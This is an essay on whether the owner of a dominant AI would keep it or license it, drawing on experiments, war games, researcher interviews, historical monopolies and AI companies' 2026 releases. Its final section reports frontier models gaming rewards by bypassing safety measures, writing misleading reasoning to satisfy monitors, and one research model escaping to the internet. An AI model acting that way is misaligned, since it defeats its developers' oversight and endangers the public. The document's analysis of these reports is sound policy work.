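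Moellers, Normann and Snyder (2017), in *Communication in vertical markets*, repeated the version with secret offers and new partners, then let players send each other messages. Private messages between the supplier and each retailer closed about half the gap between the quantity on offer and the most profitable quantity. A conversation open to all three players closed about half the rest. But the retailers used the conversation to bargain, and nearly all the extra profit went to them. When a retailer tried to arrange an exclusive deal, the market was oversupplied because nobody could enforce it.

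In an experiment published in 2011, Normann found that markets with two suppliers and two retailers were significantly less competitive when one supplier owned a retailer. Some economists argue that such a supplier will withhold supplies to raise a competing retailer's costs, while others reply that this can't happen in equilibrium, because withholding isn't the supplier's most profitable response to what the other firms do. The results fit a version of equilibrium in which players make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more profit it loses them. Owning a business that competes with customers may therefore reduce competition even when those customers have another supplier, as buyers of AI do today.

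These experiments provide little evidence about whether an owner would choose to enter its customers' business, because the experimenters decided which suppliers owned a retailer. In the 2001 experiment, the outside retailer also had nothing to contribute, since it sold the same product at the same cost and the supplier's own retailer could serve the whole market. This resembles the case of a drastic improvement without a capacity limit, where the owner has no use for a licensee. The students mostly recognised that shutting out the competitor was profitable, but the experiment can't show whether they would have shut out a retailer with its own customers or expertise.

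### War games between companies and states

Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI, includes governments as players, whereas the suppliers in the laboratory didn't have to worry about a government seizing their business. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

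In each turn, which represents about two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects. It can do either in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Most games had 8 to 12 players. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. AI companies arranged four games for their own staff. Five others took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI.

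No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. However, large leads were uncommon, and two or more teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. In many games, a team stole another's weights or research secrets, sometimes so late that the victim learned only at the end that it had lost its lead.

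Companies shared mainly with their own governments. The players representing China and its technology company usually planned their moves together without being told to. American companies also sided with their government, but often wanted favourable regulation in return and sometimes secretly broke their commitments. In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, but at least one of them usually broke the agreement. The paper's list of recurring storylines doesn't include a company licensing its AI to other firms under public supervision.

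Towards the end of a game, governments often tried to take over the companies. The Chinese government usually managed to nationalise its company, while the American government more often settled for a partnership. In many of these partnerships, the company kept the final decision on deploying the AI and the state provided military protection. The American players very rarely used the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private production for national defence. The facilitators attribute this to the influence and wealth the companies had built up by then.

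The game's rules helped to produce this result, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for the premise that nobody can make an owner share. An American team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks, which the designers included to represent opposition in Congress or a challenge in the courts.

An owner that escaped its own government still had to deal with foreign ones. In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, for example when China and Tencent launched a cyberattack on Alphabet. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often depends on an earlier agreement that lets the losing states keep their independence. The winner might break such an agreement once it had the AI, so they suggest building technical restrictions into the AI and letting the other side inspect its development. This would require rival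 states to cooperate on their most sensitive technology.

Players often objected that it was unrealistic for one company to become rich enough to "capture the future". They may have been right, but the facilitators suspect that some simply found it hard to imagine, and cite the power of the East India Company in the 1700s as a precedent. If real officials also find it hard to imagine, they may intervene too late. Governments in the games were usually slow to make policy, and mostly responded to problems caused by AI that companies had already developed.

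The evidence from these games is informal. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they mostly describe frequencies with words such as "often" rather than numbers. The game also had no teams for start-ups, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since overtaken many larger companies in AI. The games show what well-informed people try when the rules reward them for winning, but not how likely a real company would be to escape nationalisation.

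### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. They found seven through publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five worked at other companies or non-profits.

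The interviewers asked whether organisations would release AI that could significantly speed up AI research or keep it internal. The paper gives two different counts of the answers. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments. In the results section, 20 people clearly addressed the question. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more nuanced answers.

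Ten people are a much smaller majority than 17, if they are a majority at all. The abstract's broader wording may explain part of the difference, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. The lower figure seems safer because it comes with a full breakdown. The abstract also lists concentration of power among participants' most common concerns, but according to the results section, it came up in only six interviews.

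Participants generally used the term "internal use" to mean that the public and commercial customers would have no access, but government agencies might. So even the lower figure isn't a count of people who expected an owner to keep its AI from everyone.

The most common reason for expecting internal use, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. In 10 interviews, participants mentioned the shortage of computing power. One estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise cost $1,000,000 in salaries. At that rate, a company short of chips would refuse a customer's offer of $900,000 for the same capacity. In six interviews, participants expected companies to worry about distillation or other ways for the AI's abilities to spread. One thought a company would withhold its best model but distil it into cheaper ones for customers.

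Money was also the most common reason for expecting release, mentioned in 10 interviews. A start-up founder argued that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to persuade investors. This argument would be weaker if an owner could finance itself by using its AI instead of depending on investors. Another reason, mentioned in four interviews, would still apply. A researcher at a frontier company pointed out that AI developers know far less about other fields than their customers do, which gives developers "vast incentives" to trade with them.

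In seven interviews, participants thought the government might prevent companies from keeping such AI to themselves. One researcher at a frontier company predicted, "The US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them." Others expected a slower process of reporting requirements, evaluations and compulsory access for government agencies. None of these measures would by itself give other firms the right to use the AI. When asked about policy, many participants preferred reporting and monitoring to fixed limits on what companies may develop.

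The sample was small and not random. Only 14% of those invited took part, and people who accept an hour's interview about automated AI research may take the idea more seriously than those who decline. The interviewers had already asked participants about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research quickly leads to superintelligence, and this may have influenced their answers. Anthropic's Claude, an AI system, helped sort the answers into categories. The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages.

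Forecasting markets could in principle provide a larger sample, but the available question is only loosely related to whether an owner would keep its AI. In Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling a model...*, people bet play money on what kind of company will build artificial general intelligence, defined as a single model that can do any task a human can. In April 2026, the market had apparently 88 traders and gave a 67% chance that the builder would be a company that sells access to models through an API. Such a company could still keep its best model and sell older ones. Traders also disagreed about whether Google should count, since its main product is its search engine.

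None of these studies has tested a real owner with a large lead. The students risked only a few dollars, and the war-game players had nothing at stake outside the game. The researchers interviewed were mostly predicting other people's decisions. A real owner might give up billions of dollars by keeping its AI, or a lasting advantage by licensing it, and it would have to decide without knowing whether its government was about to seize the AI.

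## Historical cases of owners who kept, licensed or were made to share

Several owners have held a large lead in an important technology other than AI. After the Second World War, the United States had the only atomic bombs. The telephone company AT&T had the transistor, United Shoe Machinery supplied most of the machines in American shoe factories, and the University of Toronto had insulin. The investment firm Renaissance Technologies has an unusually profitable way of trading. For each owner, it helps to ask how large the lead was, what the owner gained by keeping the technology, how much of it leaked, and who could make the owner share it.

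### Atomic energy

Britain at first led the work on an atomic bomb. In July 1941, a committee of British scientists set out the steps for building a uranium bomb, and President Roosevelt soon proposed a joint project. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British were unenthusiastic, partly because they thought they were ahead in the science. A year later, Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the minister in charge was calling its research "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists join them. When the two countries pooled their work in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Churchill had to let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

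The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after the Second World War. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs and reactors) in the country. The Commission also became the only owner of plants that made the material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb. Congress compensated anyone who already owned fissile material, and cancelled patents on producing it or using it in weapons.

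Private firms could run the Commission's plants as contractors and borrow small amounts of material for research. The Commission could also license industrial uses of atomic energy, but generally only if they produced no new fissile material. A uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so this condition ruled out private nuclear power stations.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is weaker evidence than it seems that a government could nationalise a dominant AI. The US government had paid for the wartime bomb project and already controlled it. Congress was mostly keeping what the state had built, which is easier than taking a technology from a company that understands it better than the government does.

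Congress also forbade exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until it had declared that effective international safeguards existed. It made no exception for Britain, although Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue full collaboration after the war. Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the agreement. In November 1945 President Truman signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, recorded in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that Truman later said he had understood these words to cover only basic science, not help with building plants.

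Britain had uranium to bargain with. From July 1946 Britain and the United States split new ore equally, so stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. Under a new deal in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and agreed to exchange information in nine areas. The deal also ended the Quebec Agreement, which had required British consent before the Americans used the bomb. The United States had to negotiate for uranium despite its monopoly on the bomb, though Arneson acknowledged that it still shared less than Britain wanted.

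After the United States cut it off, Britain secretly began its own nuclear weapons programme in January 1947. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had argued that Britain couldn't accept an American monopoly. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952. The Soviet Union had tested one in 1949, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb and passed on what he learned. The United States agreed to full nuclear cooperation with Britain only in 1958, by which time Britain had its own bombs and the first Soviet satellites had made American leaders feel vulnerable.

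### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. That March, a State Department committee proposed an international authority that would own the world's materials and plants for making them. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of countries that broke the rules. The United States would scrap its bombs only after the authority was established.

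The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order, with a ban on all nuclear weapons first and measures to check compliance afterwards. The Department of Energy's official history, *Negotiating International Control*, describes a debate in which neither side showed any willingness to compromise. The Americans were sending their soldiers home and didn't want to give up the bomb while Soviet troops threatened Europe. The Soviet Union continued its own bomb project. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains, the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

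The order of steps in the Baruch Plan favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would still have known how to make more after scrapping them. An AI developer that proposed international control only once it was far ahead would give its rivals the same reason to refuse.

### From state monopoly to licences

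Eight years after the first Act, Congress let private firms own reactors in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors and production plants | The Commission owns them, apart from small research facilities | Firms may own them under licence |
| Fissile material | State property | Still state property, but commercial licensees pay to use it |
| Patents | None for making fissile material or weapons | None for weapons; the Commission can make owners of other important patents license them for a reasonable royalty |
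| Other countries | No exchange of information about industrial uses | Exchange under agreements that the president approves, but not of weapon designs |

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a system close to licensed production. The Atomic Energy Commission had to license every commercial applicant that met its conditions, so it couldn't reserve the industry for a favoured company. Licences lasted up to 40 years, and before granting one the Commission had to ask the attorney general whether the licence would harm competition. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could take back the fissile material and order a plant to operate, with compensation for the owner.

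The main change between the two Acts was that the American lead had shrunk. In 1946 the government was protecting a monopoly on atomic weapons. Attorney General Brownell explained in a speech, *Atomic Energy and Free Enterprise* (1957), that by 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb and were making progress towards commercial nuclear power. Electricity cost more abroad, so nuclear power could become competitive there sooner than in the United States. Secrecy about reactors now protected much less, and it held American industry back against foreign competitors. In *Public Law 235* (1951), Congress had already begun to allow some restricted data to go to other nations.

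The government had also come to want private money. President Eisenhower, in his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, said the new rules would eventually relieve taxpayers of the enormous cost of commercial atomic power. The Commission wanted to give up its monopoly. Under its chairman Gordon Dean, it had recommended that companies be allowed to own reactors, according to Time. In 1954 its five members warned Congress that keeping complete government control could change American society as much as nuclear power itself (Time).

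Nobody compelled the United States to make these changes. It licensed the civilian technology, where it needed money and faced competition, and kept the weapons, which gave it power. An AI's owner would find it harder to separate the two, because the same model might design both medicines and weapons.

Licensing created a new worry about monopoly, because the Commission's contractors had spent years learning a technology that other firms had never been allowed to see. Eisenhower feared they would use patents to keep newcomers out. Congress therefore gave the Commission its power to make patent owners grant licences, but only for patents whose owners applied before September 1959. Brownell reported in 1957 that this rule had caused no special problems and that more than 1,000 people and firms had permits to see technical information. But he said nearly all the work was still experimental,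 so there was hardly a market to monopolise yet. Partners that helped a government run a secret AI would start with a similar advantage over other licensees.

The US government gave up its control slowly. It legally owned all the fissile material in private reactors until 1964, according to notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. This was a practical way to supervise licensees, because an inspector could weigh the uranium and the government could take it back. Legal title to an AI's weights would give a government much less control, because weights are easy to copy.

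### AT&T and the transistor

AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, invented the transistor in December 1947. Just over a year later, the US Department of Justice sued AT&T for shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone companies, which bought their equipment from its subsidiary, Western Electric.

While the lawsuit was pending, AT&T licensed the transistor widely. In 1952 about 40 companies each paid a $25,000 advance on royalties and sent engineers to more than a week of lectures and factory visits. One of them, Texas Instruments, was selling transistors made of silicon instead of germanium two years later. The lawsuit made keeping the transistor to itself look risky, but AT&T had other reasons to license it. Its business was telephone service, and it could benefit from other firms' improvements to the transistor.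 It also had no plans to make most of the radios, computers and hearing aids that could use one.

The lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones. It also had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications. AT&T therefore had little reason to guard its non-telephone patents, since it could not charge for the existing ones or use them to enter new markets.

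*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) studies how the 1956 decree affected later invention by comparing AT&T's patents with similar patents of other owners, which the decree didn't affect. It measures how much other inventors built on the patents by counting the later patents that cite them, according to a summary on AcaWiki. If both groups had the same prospects before 1956, a later difference in citations is probably due to the decree.

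An earlier version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the decree increased follow-on innovation, measured by later inventors' citations of AT&T's patents, by 17%. Most of the increase came from young and small companies. This makes sense because large firms could often trade their own patents for a licence from AT&T, whereas new firms had nothing to trade.

The published study finds that free patents produced a lasting increase in other industries but no measurable increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. The likely reason is that AT&T's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric. A rival could now legally copy a telephone switch, but the main customer still wouldn't buy from it. If an AI's owner also controlled the hospitals or the cloud services that licensees needed, a licence alone might achieve equally little.

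The 17% figure may overstate the benefit to society. If some inventors built on AT&T's free patents instead of other companies' patents, AT&T's citations would rise and the comparison group's would fall, even if total invention stayed the same. Citation counts also give trivial and important improvements equal weight. Still, this is the only one of these cases in which researchers have compared the shared technology with similar technology that its owners didn't have to share.

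The decree was also easy to carry out. A patent consists of a published description of an invention and a right to stop others from using that invention. The government only had to remove the right, and AT&T didn't have to hand over anything secret. Making transistors from the description was harder, so it mattered that AT&T was willing to teach its licensees in 1952. An owner that keeps an AI has published nothing, so removing a patent right would not be enough to let others use it.

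### Machines for rent

An owner can also put its technology in customers' factories without selling it. United Shoe Machinery, formed by a merger in 1899, leased its most important machines and refused to sell them. In 1953 Judge Charles Wyzanski found that it supplied at least 75%, and probably 85%, of American demand for shoe machinery.

United had this lead for decades but didn't take over shoemaking. It had more than a thousand customers, many of them small, and it charged them partly by how much they used the machines. This resembles the case Arrow described, in which an inventor collects a monopoly profit from competing producers through royalties. United had little to gain from making shoes itself, and its customers knew more about fashions and shops than it did.

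Leasing also protected United's lead. A company that sells durable machines eventually has to compete with its own second-hand ones, but United got its machines back. Its leases lasted ten years and required customers to use each machine at full capacity if they had enough work for it, which made it difficult to try a competitor's. Returning a machine early cost more if the customer was switching to a rival. Leasing therefore made copies hard to sell, even though competitors could learn about the technology by inspecting machines in customers' factories.

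Wyzanski ruled that United had illegally monopolised the market. He ordered it to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, shorten its leases, drop the full-capacity rule and license its patents for reasonable royalties. He refused the government's request to split the company into three, mainly because United made all its machines in one factory, which he saw no practical way of dividing. The owner of an AI would be much easier to divide in this respect, since three companies could each receive a full copy of the weights, though they would still have to share out the staff and chips.

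Selling the machines didn't bring enough competition. In 1968 the Supreme Court allowed the government to ask for stronger measures, and in 1969, 22 years after the government brought the case, United agreed to sell off part of its business.

IBM followed a similar policy with the machines that businesses used to sort and count punched cards. In 1936 the Supreme Court stopped it from requiring customers to use only IBM's cards. In January 1956, one day after the AT&T decree, IBM agreed to sell its machines on terms that didn't make leasing much more attractive than buying. Both companies had to change their terms for customers, but neither had to offer outsiders a machine it had reserved for its own use.

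### Insulin

The University of Toronto licensed manufacturers to make insulin and supervised them, an arrangement that an owner with a large lead would refuse, according to the argument for keeping. In early 1922, the university's researchers were the only people who could make an insulin extract pure enough to treat diabetes. Children with the disease usually died within a few years, and parents would have paid almost anything to save them. The university could have kept production to itself or sold one company the exclusive rights.

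The University of Toronto's main problem was making enough insulin. As the historian Michael Bliss recounts in *The Discovery of Insulin* (1982), its laboratories had great trouble producing the extract in larger quantities, and for a time in early 1922 they could hardly make it at all. In May the university turned to Eli Lilly, an American drug company experienced in making extracts from animal glands. Lilly got exclusive US rights for an experimental year in return for sharing what it learned about production, and was soon making far more insulin than Toronto could. An owner with little production capacity gains more from licensing, as in the economic example in which each firm could make only 20 units.

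The researchers' aims also mattered, because they wanted the patent mainly to stop anyone else from patenting the method and monopolising insulin. They sold their patent rights to the university for a dollar each. The university collected royalties and spent them on research, but it had no shareholders who would gain from a higher price.

Supervision was also in the university's interest. Batches of early insulin varied in strength, and an overdose could kill a patient by lowering blood sugar too far. The university therefore tested samples from its licensees. A few deaths from bad insulin could have discredited the treatment. A profit-seeking owner might accept supervision of its AI for the same reason, if customers would otherwise be afraid to use it.

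The University of Toronto risked losing control of insulin to its first licensee, Eli Lilly. Lilly found a much better way to purify insulin and applied to patent the method. This alarmed the university, because a licensee that owned a crucial improvement could have become the new monopolist. After Lilly's year of exclusive rights, the university licensed several other American firms. It gave the British patent rights to the Medical Research Council, a public body that supervised production in Britain.

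But licensing several producers didn't guarantee low prices. In 1941 the US government charged Lilly and two other manufacturers with fixing the price of insulin, and they paid fines without contesting the charge.

The University of Toronto shared insulin without being forced to, so it is an exception to the argument that owners keep a dominant technology unless made to share it. But the university couldn't supply the market itself or use insulin to gain power over anyone. Patients needed only the product, not the method of making it, and insulin couldn't be used to discover the next drug.

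### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies comes closest to the owner the argument describes. Its founder, the mathematician Jim Simons, hired scientists to find patterns in market prices, and the firm opened the Medallion fund in 1988 to trade on them. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after from 1988 to 2018.

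At first the firm needed other people's money. It stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993, and by 2005 it had returned the money of those who remained. Since then almost all the investors have been current and former employees. As in the trading example, Medallion's own purchases move prices against it, so beyond a certain size more money earns very little. Once the employees were rich enough to fill the fund themselves, keeping outside investors meant leaving less room for their own money.

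Medallion pays out its profits instead of reinvesting them all, because its method doesn't work on a much larger scale. A $10 billion fund growing by 39% a year would reach about $270 billion in ten years, but Medallion has stayed near $10 billion. An owner with a large and lasting edge still can't use it to take over the economy if the edge works only in a market of limited size. The owner of an AI that could do most kinds of work would have far more places to invest the profits.

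Renaissance still sells outsiders access to other funds, which trade more slowly, can hold much more money, and have had far lower returns. In 2020 its largest fund for outsiders lost about a fifth of its value while Medallion made one of its biggest gains. This arrangement is similar to an AI company selling customers an older model while keeping its best one for internal use.

Renaissance protects its methods with secrecy and contracts instead of patents, which would require it to publish them. Leaks have still been possible, and the firm sued two researchers who left for a competitor in the early 2000s. Other firms have built profitable trading systems, but none is known to have matched Medallion's record over such a long period.

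The US government has never tried to make Renaissance share its method. It has no obvious reason to, since the public loses little when one fund trades better than others. But it did dispute the firm's taxes, and in 2021 Simons and other investors agreed to pay up to about $7 billion to settle.

### The cases compared

| Owner | Lead | Gain from keeping | What leaked | Who could compel sharing | Outcome |
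|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (atomic energy) | Only bombs for four years | Military power | Designs, through spies; other states also built their own bombs | No one; Britain could bargain with uranium | Kept weapons, licensed reactors after eight years |
| AT&T (transistor) | First to invent it | Little outside telephones | Published patents; AT&T taught licensees the rest | US government, through the courts | Licensed for fees, then without royalties |
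| United Shoe Machinery | At least 75% of its market for decades | Little; renting to shoemakers paid well | Designs visible in customers' factories | US government, after long litigation | Rented, then also had to sell |
| University of Toronto (insulin) | First usable extract | Little; it couldn't make enough | Published research; methods shared with licensees | No one tried | Licensed under its own supervision |
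| Renaissance (Medallion) | Exceptional returns for over 30 years | Very large, up to the fund's maximum size | Some, through departing staff | No one tried | Kept, with other funds for outsiders |

The table suggests that owners keep a technology when they can use it fully themselves and sharing would reduce its value to them. This was true of the United States and Renaissance, but not of Toronto, or of AT&T outside the telephone business. The pattern is only tentative because the table includes these cases for their fame. People rarely write books about companies that licensed a useful machine on ordinary terms, and an owner that kept a profitable method completely secret wouldn't appear in any history. In most of the cases, several things also changed at once. By 1954 the United States had lost its monopoly and was also looking for private money, so the case can't show which of the two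 would have been enough by itself.

None of these technologies could improve itself. Transistors eventually helped engineers design better transistors, but this took many years and the work of thousands of people in competing firms. A court took two decades to deal with United Shoe Machinery, but the company had changed little by the end. If an AI speeds up its own development, its owner's lead might grow far larger between the start of a lawsuit and the judgment.

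The private owners also depended on a much stronger state. AT&T needed the courts to collect its bills, United needed them to get its machines back, and Renaissance needed them to hold former employees to their contracts. When a judge or a tax authority made a demand, these owners argued, delayed and settled, but they didn't consider resisting by force. The United States was the only owner in these cases that could have resisted anyone, and it opened its technology only when that suited it.

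## What AI companies have done with their best models

No AI company can yet support itself by using its own technology, as Renaissance does. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on money from customers and investors. But in 2026 they and Google limited access to some of their strongest models, and by November some employees wanted future models never to go on sale.

A company might restrict a model to keep the profits for itself, to prevent harm, to save scarce chips, or because a government asked it to. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, and a company can have several at once.

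### Restricted releases

In April 2026, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.7 on general sale and gave a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to partners in Project Glasswing. Besanson modelled restricted access in response to this release and expects such restrictions to stay profitable for longer than ordinary discrimination between customers, because competition among the models on general sale doesn't reduce the advantage of having the better one.

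Anthropic's later releases fit the safety explanation better. By November it was selling Fable 5.2 to everyone, and only vetted users could get Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The restriction had shrunk from a whole model to its most dangerous functions, as one would expect if the company feared misuse and needed time to build safeguards. A chip shortage could explain the April restriction, since a few partners need much less computing power than the public does. But removing safeguards doesn't make a model need more chips, so a shortage can't easily explain the November restriction. Profit could also have played a part in April if the partners paid a premium for early access.

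OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. It gave selected organisations access before ChatGPT subscribers and limited the strongest cyber functions to selected users. It sold the rest of the model widely, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to keep Astra's commercial value to itself.

On 30 September, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives safety as the reason. Google's main product is its search engine, so delaying an AI release hurts it less than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. This makes its restraint weaker evidence of how much a company would sacrifice for safety. In all three cases, a government could also have asked for the restriction without either side announcing it.

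### Unreleased models that prove theorems

Companies also use models that no outsider can buy. In late August 2026, OpenAI began training a model more capable than any it had released. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. They put the new model to work on all six that were still open. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the result, a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. By the final stage, 10,000 AI agents were working on the problem at once, and the computing cost millions of dollars, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says AI solved one of math's hardest problems in days*.

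On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with an unreleased research version of Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written.

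The volunteers who maintain Lean's library of theorems certified the proof a day later. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as the library already defined it, so Claude had not proved an easier statement with the same name. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof.

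The companies' other claims are less secure:

| Claim | Who made it | What outsiders have confirmed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down | OpenAI, 8 September | A Cambridge-led team thinks the Lean code does contain a solution | The code doesn't match the written paper |
| They can break down even with no outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | Nothing reported in the first week | A numerical certificate on which the proof depends |
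| The Kakeya conjecture is true in any number of dimensions; the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI, 26 October | Experts have the AI's output and are studying it | A verdict |
| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | OpenAI, 26 October | Five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November | The written proof; the second half of the prize problem |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge, 20 November | The statement and the Lean proof are correct | An explanation that people can follow |

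The mismatch in the first row probably isn't fatal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI suggested its models may have found two different proofs. Alpöge has a different problem. He admits that he doesn't yet fully understand the parts of the argument that Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

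These results show that both companies have had better models than they were selling, but not that using a model earns more than selling it. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a problem with a $1 million prize, which it says it won't claim. It gained publicity, which is most useful to a company that means to sell the model or raise money from investors.

Developers haven't necessarily decided to keep the models they haven't released. OpenAI's model was only days old when it found the Navier–Stokes proof, and developers normally use a new model internally while testing it for release. A model that needs thousands of agents to do its best work may also be too expensive for most customers.

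OpenAI has been more secretive about Yang–Mills. It had its committee publish about a million lines of Lean code, but not the AI's 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that nobody has given a reason for withholding it. The committee had wanted to be sure the proof was correct before releasing it, but it has now accepted the result. OpenAI might not want competitors to study how its model reasons, though the committee members also admit they don't fully understand the text.

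The Navier–Stokes result led to a dispute between OpenAI and two of its customers. Alpöge and Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI began its own attempt only after hearing about their work, and that the two of them had put all their drafts into Codex. OpenAI's researchers deny giving their model this material. The company later said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out.

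If the data did help, information leaked from customers to the owner, the reverse of the leak in premise 3. An owner that sells access can learn which problems its best customers are working on and how they approach them. It loses this information if it keeps its AI to itself, and it may also lose it if customers stop trusting it with their drafts.

### Employees who want models kept inside

Some people at both companies would go further than delaying a release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who say the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. The options under discussion include reserving frontier models for internal deployment and no longer training new ones.

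The sources describe two causes. The first is that developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward in unintended ways, such as bypassing a safety measure to get a higher score. The second is that researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, but the most advanced models reportedly write down less of it, or write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring them.

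An OpenAI spokesperson said that its new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic added that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) notes that neither company has formally decided to stop releasing models.

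Anthropic's answer is good because it separates the danger of customers misusing a model from the danger of the model itself escaping or deceiving its developers. Keeping a model inside the company can reduce the first danger, but the second exists even when the model is only used internally. The problems Mills describes are mostly of the second kind, so they are a better argument for not running the models than for keeping them in-house. Unreleased models have already caused harm outside the companies, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

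On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got around the barriers between it and the internet. This is stronger evidence of a safety motive than any restricted release, because OpenAI gave up its own use of the models as well as its customers'. However, the pause lasted only 11 days, and a company that wanted only profit might also have stopped to avoid lawsuits.

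Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety by releasing the models. The argument for keeping a dominant AI is that its owner would profit more by withholding it, but these employees apparently still expect the profit motive to lead to sales.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a safety proposal to limit outsiders to applications for businesses, science and mathematics instead of releasing the models' full capabilities. The company would then control what people could do with the AI, which would make misuse harder. But it would also decide which applications existed and could reserve the most profitable ones for itself, as a profit-seeking owner would want.

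### Competing with customers

AI companies have moved into their customers' businesses mainly in programming. Cursor, a coding application, relied largely on Anthropic's models and was one of Anthropic's best customers. In February 2025 Anthropic launched a competing product, Claude Code. A year later Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held over 70% of the market, in roughly equal shares, according to figures cited by Brookings. OpenAI has its own coding product, Codex, and Google has two.

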